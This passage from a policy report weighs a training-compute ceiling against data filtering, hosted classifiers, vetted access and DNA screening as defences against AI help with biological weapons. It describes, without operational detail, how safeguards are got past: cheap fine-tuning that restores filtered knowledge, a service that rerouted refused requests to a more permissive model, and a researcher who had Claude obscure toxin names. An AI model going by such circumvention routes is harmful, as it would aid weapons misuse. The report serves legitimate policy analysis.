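4. Give evidence of how much risk the models add.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was a 2023 study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues, which described a threat but gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. The test can also weigh against publishing. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open-weight models had made much easier to produce and existing defences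 did little to stop.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework can't settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The same limits apply to deciding whether to ban training.

Within months, the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), summarized the six steps. Developers have since used the comparison to justify releases. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared its open-weight coding model with three other open-weight models on tests of biological and chemical knowledge. The new model did no better, so Meta concluded that releasing it was "unlikely to lead to additional risk of catastrophic outcomes". OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss, as Wallace and colleagues describe. But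 these comparisons of test scores cover only part of Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still listed the marginal risk of openly released models as an open question.

### How far the public models trail

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI found that the average lag on a general capability index had been four months since January 2026. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

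The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has measured longer lags. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

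Part of the disagreement probably comes from public test questions, which developers can train their models to answer. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. It scored 91% on a public set of graduate science questions, where Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%, but 42% on an unpublished software test, where Mythos Preview scored 80%.

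It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In autumn 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, reported that it scored 55 on one general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

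None of these figures is for biology. Epoch AI has measured the lag separately for cybersecurity, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it was six to seven months in October. The nearest equivalent for biology is the gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI's altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. That result comes from a single mid-2025 model that OpenAI had trained specially for the study.

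The general scores do allow a comparison with the model that first worried Anthropic. The table gives Epoch AI's figures from May 2026.

| Model | Released | Weights public | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No | 143.4 | Not known |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Yes | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
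| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Yes | 151.6 | No estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No | 158.2 | No estimate |

By April 2026 the best public model in the table was about 8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4, the same as the average gap between open and closed models. The scores have wide margins of error, and a model can be good at mathematics and programming without being good at virology. Even so, public models are unlikely to still be clearly worse than Claude Opus 4 at biology.

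The three public models released by January 2026 that have compute estimates all took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, though the estimates are rough. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would not have stopped any of them, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped them if states had adopted it before 2025.

### What makers and governments have tested

Western developers have published some testing of their open-weight models for weapons risks. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough. Meta's page for Llama 4 mentions a trial of whether the model would help attackers, but gives no results.

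The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and much less information is available about them. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI found that the model answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

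In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on nearly 400 prompts that a model should refuse, at least when they come from the general public. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if people can freely download capable models that lack them.

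Marginal uplift depends partly on whether a model refuses, which capability scores don't measure. A novice may get more help from a public model that answers than from a stronger closed model that refuses, so the closed frontier model might add nothing for that person. In that case, stopping the training of its successor would protect people only if someone would otherwise have stolen the successor, published it or bypassed its refusals.

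A trial could measure what a ceiling adds directly by giving one group the best downloadable model and another group a newer closed one. The large laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not measure this because its participants used only closed models.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, this stops some new downloads, but every existing copy still works and users can share copies directly. Restricting who may download a model doesn't help much. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon spread to the public.

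Governments may not even know who is using a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compares this to the spread of telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. Removing a model would be even harder, because a copied file is easier to hide than network equipment installed in known places.

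States have some power over published models, because the largest ones are too big for ordinary computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, and most other users would also have to rent. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting a model know which model they are running, so they could work with its developer to watch for misuse. This wouldn't catch a group with its own servers, and it would soon stop catching individuals too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

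Miotti and Wasil's proposed ban on possession at least addresses the right problem. But enforcing it against people who keep a copy on a private disk would require searches that few governments would accept. Although some careful users would comply, anyone planning an attack would not.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, also points out this irreversibility. The paper suggests leaving the most dangerous skills out of the next widely available models and, for some skills, giving access only to vetted researchers. Like a ceiling, these measures would work only for models not yet published.

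### Two opposite conclusions

If public models already give the help with biological and chemical weapons that people fear, a ceiling comes too late to prevent it. If they don't, a ceiling set at the amount of compute used to train them could keep that help from becoming public, because no one could train a model with more compute and publish it.

Suppose 100 people attempt a biological attack over some period, and model A is already public. Without a ceiling, developers would publish model B and then the still more capable model C. The table gives invented numbers of successful attacks in two possible worlds.

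| Best help available | Successes if A is weak | Successes if A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and textbooks only | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 7 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 |

Whether model A is weak or strong, model C adds seven successful attacks compared with the internet alone. A ceiling at model A's level would prevent six of them if A is weak but only two if A is strong. The other five would then happen despite the ceiling, and only other defences, such as screening DNA orders, could reduce that number.

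Whether a ceiling would come too late to prevent help with known weapons depends partly on the standard of proof. People who think doubt about a model's safety is enough to justify a limit would have set it below Claude Opus 4. Public models now probably match that model, so by this standard the feared help is already public and a ceiling is too late to prevent it. People who want a laboratory trial to demonstrate the help first can believe that a ceiling would still be in time, but they also have less reason to want one yet.

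A ceiling has a better chance of coming in time to prevent help with novel weapons. If Anthropic and OpenAI were right in September 2026 that none of their models could replace the rare experts such a weapon requires, the weaker public models of the time couldn't either, and a ceiling might still prevent the public from getting that help.

The first of three difficulties, however, is that a ceiling would stop public models from improving through scale but not in other ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 used almost the same amount of compute as the updated DeepSeek-R1 from roughly six months earlier, but scored about 4 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so the true gain could be smaller. This kind of progress would continue under a ceiling, though perhaps more slowly. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American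 models, and under a ceiling there would be no stronger models to copy.

Second, a limit on new training would not remove the closed models that are already more capable than the public ones. If someone stole or published one of them, public capabilities would immediately advance by several months without any new training.

The third difficulty is timing. A dangerous result from a closed model warns governments about what people will be able to download, but only about four to eight months ahead, because that is how far public models lag behind. MIRI expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect, so if the lag stays the same, the public will have models as good as today's best closed ones before any ceiling starts. Negotiators should therefore estimate marginal uplift against the public models they expect on the starting date, which will make the benefit of a ceiling look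 smaller than a comparison with today's public models would.

### Risk that grows in small steps

As the Frontier Model Forum warned, judging each release only against the last can hide a danger that grows in small steps.

Gains across several OpenAI models have added up to about 17 percentage points on the Virology Capabilities Test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, when expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A year later, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra reached about 58% in September 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for the model OpenAI released in November. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change in biological capabilities" in that model.

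Suppose a rule let developers publish any model that beat the previous one by less than 10 points. All three models after o3 would pass, with gains of about 8, 6 and 3 points, even though the total gain is about 17 points. These models are closed, so no one has applied such a rule to them, but open-weight models could improve through similarly small steps.

Developers could also raise the baseline themselves. Meta compared its coding model with three others, one of which was its own Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison did no harm here, because the new model was no better than the old ones. But a developer that published a slightly more dangerous model every few months could cite its own previous release as the baseline each time.

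The usual reply is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, saying analysts can compare a model with situations other than the present one, including hypothetical ones. Measured against the expert average, the lead has clearly grown, from about 22 points for o3 to about 39 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A fixed baseline causes the opposite problem by making regulators attribute existing dangers to new models. If older public models were well above the permitted level, regulators would have to block a new model that was no more capable, even though blocking it would protect nobody. A fixed baseline also gets harder to use in trials as it ages, since researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023.

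A government considering a ceiling needs both measures. It needs a fixed baseline to see whether the total danger has grown enough to require some action, and marginal uplift to see how much of that danger a particular action would remove.

A ceiling affects every model that developers would otherwise train for years, so the comparison also has to look beyond the next release. In the example where model A is weak, the ceiling prevents two successful attacks per 100 attempts compared with model B, but six compared with model C. If better methods raised the number of successes under the ceiling from two to five per 100 attempts by the time model C would have appeared, the ceiling would prevent three successful attacks instead of six.

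## Whether filtered training data and deployment safeguards could do the job instead

For models that stay on their developers' servers, safeguards can probably prevent much of the weapons help that a compute ceiling targets, while leaving the models available for most other work. Open-weight models are harder to protect because users can remove most safeguards. Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard for these models, but someone with the right data can undo it cheaply.

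### Removing documents before training

A language model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so a developer can remove dangerous documents from the data before training starts. Developers usually do this with a classifier, a smaller program that scores how likely each document is to be dangerous, and discard everything above a chosen score. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous documents but also removes more ordinary science.

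O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the main training documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a classifier to review the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The classifier added less than 1% to the training compute.

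The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of biological knowledge related to weapons. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections had been added afterwards. Protections added afterwards usually hide knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

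Supplying the right documents was a much easier way around the filter. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still use dangerous facts it finds online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model adds little, because its user could have done the same search. That is only partly reassuring, since a novice may not understand the results and a model can explain them. A second safeguard stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

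The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with laboratory work. Kyle O'Brien has since warned in a LessWrong post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve. A more capable model can presumably do more with whatever documents its user finds.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. This removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, but that lead was already small. Filtering caused no significant loss of ordinary abilities. The experiment also showed how hard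 it is to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it as a second check on real ones.

### Filtering measured in compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measure a filter's effect as an equivalent cut in training compute, which allows a rough comparison with a compute ceiling. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge instead. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which spares the harmless parts of a page. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had the effect of a 30-fold cut. Both methods worked better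 on larger models, and neither noticeably reduced the largest models' scores in other subjects.

A ceiling reduces compute for every subject, while this filter had the same effect on one subject as a 7,000-fold reduction in compute. If the ratio held at the frontier, which nobody has tested, a filtered model trained with 10^26 FLOP would predict text in the missing subject about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At a rate of sixfold a year, algorithmic progress would make up a 7,000-fold gap in about five years and a 30-fold gap in about two. The comparison overstates the benefit of filtering, though, because the filtered model would keep its general reasoning ability and could apply it to any documents it received.

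Newer methods are designed to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. It combined data filtering with repeatedly pushing the model away from medical knowledge during training. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to catch up as one trained with data filtering alone.

Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on a model trained on Wikipedia. The method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Mislabelled documents also affected it less, which matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, filters make mistakes and can lower data quality. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and release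 the reduced one to everyone else. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* describes joint research on the same problem and points out that "the knowledge is still in the model" when developers rely on refusals and classifiers.

### Filters on biological models

Specialised biological models usually come with open weights, and some developers already leave virus data out of the training set. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by training protein models of five sizes on data with and without viral proteins. The largest had 3 billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is below the level where even MIRI's draft would begin oversight.

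Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left them almost unchanged on others. The effect was greater in larger models. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. Filtered models gained only 36% as much from being made larger as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

However, further training on the missing data restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

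For a language model, the data could be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000. Most of the relevant protein data is already public. But the protein models had to be trained on data from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, so controls on new data could still help. This supports Pannu's case for restricting access to the data. A compute ceiling would not prevent the repair, which took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

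### Safeguards on models that developers host

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can check every request. Classifiers scan conversations as they happen and block or divert the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, controls who can use some of its models, rewards people who report weaknesses and investigates suspicious accounts.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, show how the system works. They are one model with two sets of safeguards, as are the 5.1 versions that followed. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable, the public version, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, according to the health-industry news outlet HLTH (2026), and Opus 5 later replaced it. Anthropic at first offered Mythos, the less restricted version, only to partners in a programme called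 Project Glasswing and to selected biology researchers.

Anthropic said that without blocking almost all biology questions at launch, it would have had to delay Fable by weeks or months to build a more precise classifier. Dangerous requests are so rare that even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10 million biology questions come from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 100,000 harmless questions, or about 11,000 for each dangerous one it catches.

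In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before the change, users had complained that harmless questions triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. People can now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork much more freely. But it still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on it. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it didn't include the share that get through in its announcement.

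Outside biology and cybersecurity, the restrictions seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores for the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. By default, Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days to check for misuse. It can also withdraw a hosted model, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the US government approved and export controls were lifted.

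Users have circumvented the safeguards on many models. Safeguards also fail when a company doesn't apply them, as happened with Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor chats. Vetting checks a person's credentials better than their intentions, and the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letter attacks would probably have passed.

### Five suspected cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology projects that the company found on its service. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The company presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for work that could serve medicine or weapons, but says the cases don't show that an attack is imminent.

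| Project | How Anthropic's classifiers responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests | An investigation found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models |
| Adapting a bird virus to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, mostly for clerical help |
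| Grant application to study how a family of viruses evades immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Catalogue and redesign of venom molecules, for medicines | Mostly allowed it | Anthropic banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported country |
| Redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Mostly allowed it | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

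Anthropic's classifiers did well at their intended task of keeping known, potentially catastrophic weapons out of novices' reach. They were much less effective against new toxins, where a drug company and a weapons programme could make the same request. In the first case, the planned location helped make the request suspicious. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time will often miss this kind of evidence, so Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who its users are and keep records of what they do. It now calls trusted-user programmes "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

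Detection also didn't end the activity. The operator in the first case regained access within days of being banned, and when Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to another company's more permissive model. One developer's safeguards can therefore lead a user to switch to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. In the third case, Opus 5 wrote the grant application. Fable uses Opus 5 as its safer substitute, so the substitute can evidently still do a good deal of skilled work, although writing a grant application is a long way from making a weapon.

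Five cases can't show how often Anthropic detects misuse, because nobody knows how many it missed. None involved Fable or Mythos, possibly because those models' stronger safeguards worked or because users found the cheaper models good enough. The cases also provide little evidence about novices, whom a compute ceiling is often meant to stop. Anthropic thinks that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, which suggests that novices are easier to catch than state-backed scientists.

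### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some ways of making a biological weapon require synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

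In the earlier hypothetical plot, a model's help with production tripled the overall chance of success. To cancel that increase, screening and other checks on suppliers would have to cut the chance of acquiring the materials from 20% to about 6.7%. That would be hard to achieve, but the checks would also protect against people who use no AI.

The main weakness of screening DNA orders is incomplete coverage. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained pieces of a dangerous virus from 36 of the 38 suppliers they tried. American rules issued that year made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Screening also can't stop someone who gets a pathogen from nature or another laboratory. Nor does it address chemical weapons, for which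 the equivalent safeguard is controlling the sale of ingredients.

AI could weaken screening as well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that current models can design sequences that screening software misses. Microsoft scientists and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the journal *Science* in October 2025, using computer-designed variants of known toxins. They worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. Defenders can improve their software without anyone agreeing to limit AI, but they will have to keep improving it.

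### Comparison with a ceiling

| Measure | Does it hold for open weights? | Does it bind unwilling developers? | Can outsiders verify it? | What legitimate use does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Partly | Only if a law requires it | Partly, by testing the finished model | Work that needs the missing knowledge |
| Classifiers and fallback | No | Only if a law requires it | Partly, by sending test requests | Virology, toxicology and similar research |
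| Vetted access and monitoring | No | Only if a law requires it | Only with access to company records | Work by people who fail vetting or need full privacy |
| DNA screening | Yes | It doesn't depend on them | Yes, with test orders | Little, apart from delayed or mistakenly refused orders |
| Compute ceiling | For new models above the limit | Yes, if their governments enforce it | Yes, by tracking chips, though less well for a low ceiling | All uses of more heavily trained models |

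A treaty limiting training compute would bind an unwilling developer only if the developer's government joined and enforced it, and the same treaty could require filtering or classifiers instead. A ceiling's advantage over these safeguards is therefore smaller than it first appears. Without a treaty, a careful company's safeguards don't restrain a careless rival, and they may not stop others from copying dangerous abilities from the company's own models. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology.

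The ceiling has a clearer advantage in verification. Inspectors can count chips without reading a developer's data, but to check a filter directly they would have to search trillions of tokens that companies treat as trade secrets. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, as saying of the large AI companies' filtering, "who knows if they do it". OpenAI says it filtered biological hazards out of gpt-oss's training data, but outsiders have to rely on its account of how it did so.

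Inspectors could test the finished model instead. If it does poorly on questions about the dangerous subject, even after some further training, the filter probably worked. Filters matter most for open-weight models, and anyone can run this test on one, but only after the developer has published the weights. A treaty would therefore have to require the test before release.

All the safeguards block fewer uses than a compute ceiling would, and developers can adjust them for particular people. A hosted model that never learned about dangerous viruses could still help a vaccine researcher if its developer gave that researcher access to a private library of papers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This would work because supplied documents were found to restore the missing knowledge, which is useful in a hosted model but a weakness in a published one.

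The largest gap that safeguards leave is therefore a capable open-weight model from a developer that doesn't filter its training data, or one whose filtering someone has undone. States could address this without limiting the size of the models developers train. They could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability, and require tested safeguards on the services they offer. Such a rule would be fairly easy to monitor, because a developer can't offer a model to the public in secret. It would do less to address theft, and it would restrict Chinese companies most, since they now publish the strongest open-weight models.

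## How many developers and training runs a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP would cover

Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2025, 12 developers had trained, or were training, at least 33 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling at that level would have blocked all 33, none of which was a specialised biological model. American companies made 26 of them. The total has grown since, but Epoch AI's detailed list ends in mid-2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025.

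### Who was above the line

| Country | Developers (number of models) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Z.ai (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, so inspectors would have had few companies to visit. Three of the 33 generate video and have no obvious bearing on weapons. The pattern by country seems to have lasted. Poleg used Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

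The estimates behind the table vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, mostly because it knew the model's size and the amount of training data. For many of the others, it worked backwards from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Eight models have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It could not rule out another 22 models, so the true number by mid-2025 might have been as high as 55.

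Six of the 33 models were estimated to have used between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including the Saudi model, one French model and two Chinese models. If those estimates are right, the developers could have complied with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP by cutting training compute by less than a fifth, which would probably have made little difference to what the models could do.

Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out serious help to novices, was probably trained with well over 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI guesses that it took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although Anthropic has since said that outsiders tend to overestimate its compute.

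### Higher and lower ceilings

The table shows how coverage changes with the level of the ceiling. The 2023 counts and the forecasts, which have 90% intervals in brackets, come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

| Models above | End of 2023 | Around mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 54 | At least 324 | None made | None made |
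| 10^24 FLOP | 19 | 50 to 100 | None made | None made |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 33, perhaps 55 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 2 or 3 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The estimate of 50 to 100 is from Scher and colleagues, and the figure of 324 is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The 2023 counts include only models notable for their performance, cost, use or influence, so part of the growth at the lower levels comes from a difference in counting.

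Lowering the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would cover more models and bring in three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which had trained strong open-weight models with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have restricted only American companies, certainly xAI and also Anthropic if Epoch AI's guess about Opus 4's training compute is right. A government that suspects its rival of choosing a ceiling that favors its own companies would have good reason to check these counts first.

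### How Kumar and Manning made their forecast

Kumar and Manning estimated how much computation the world would have for AI, and then how many models of each size it could train. They did not try to predict what each company would do.

They assumed that computation used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. This averages an outside forecast of 3.4-fold growth with the 6.3-fold growth in training compute recorded from 2017 to 2023, giving the forecast three times as much weight. They assigned 40% of the computation in 2025 and 2026 to training released models, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

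Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models with at least a tenth of its compute used 90% of that year's total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for six models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. For future years, a computer program drew models at random in each size range until the compute ran out. They ran the program 1,000 times with different assumptions.

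One influential assumption is that the largest training run uses between 5% and 50% of the year's compute. At 50%, at most two developers could train at that scale, while at 5%, up to 20 could.

The method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for their forecasts, but they had chosen the method's settings using data from the same years, which makes the test weaker. The result for 2024 is better evidence. They left that year out when fitting the trends, apart from fixing the size of its largest model, and got 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI found.

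### What has happened since

At 10^25 FLOP the forecast still looks reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above this level during 2024. Extrapolating at that pace from the 33 models of mid-2025 gives 45 by the end of that year, which equals the median forecast, and 69 by the end of 2026, against a forecast of 77. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this level within months.

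The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks too high. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above that level by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI forecast about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some larger runs may be secret. Companies may also be using their new chips for experiments and for serving users instead of for bigger training runs. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, which was slightly slower growth than Kumar and Manning assumed.

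If the median forecast is right, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP adopted in mid-2025 would have prevented about 130 models by the end of 2028. Many of their developers would presumably have trained models just below the ceiling instead, and inspectors would have had to check those runs closely.

### The EU's use of the same number

The EU's AI Act already has a 10^25 FLOP threshold, which triggers duties for developers but does not forbid training larger models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

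The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission could therefore keep a model out of Europe if its developer failed in a duty, but not because the training run was too large.

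In the EU, a fixed threshold quickly came to cover more models than its drafters intended. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, an online collection, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list fit that range, but the number of models has grown from a handful to dozens. The Act, as published by the European Commission, provides for the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, and by May 2026 the Commission was reviewing it.

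*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way is to tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change through 2028. This would keep the number of models that regulators must examine manageable, but such a threshold can't serve as a ceiling because it would rise whenever a developer trained a larger model.

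### Chips, days and dollars

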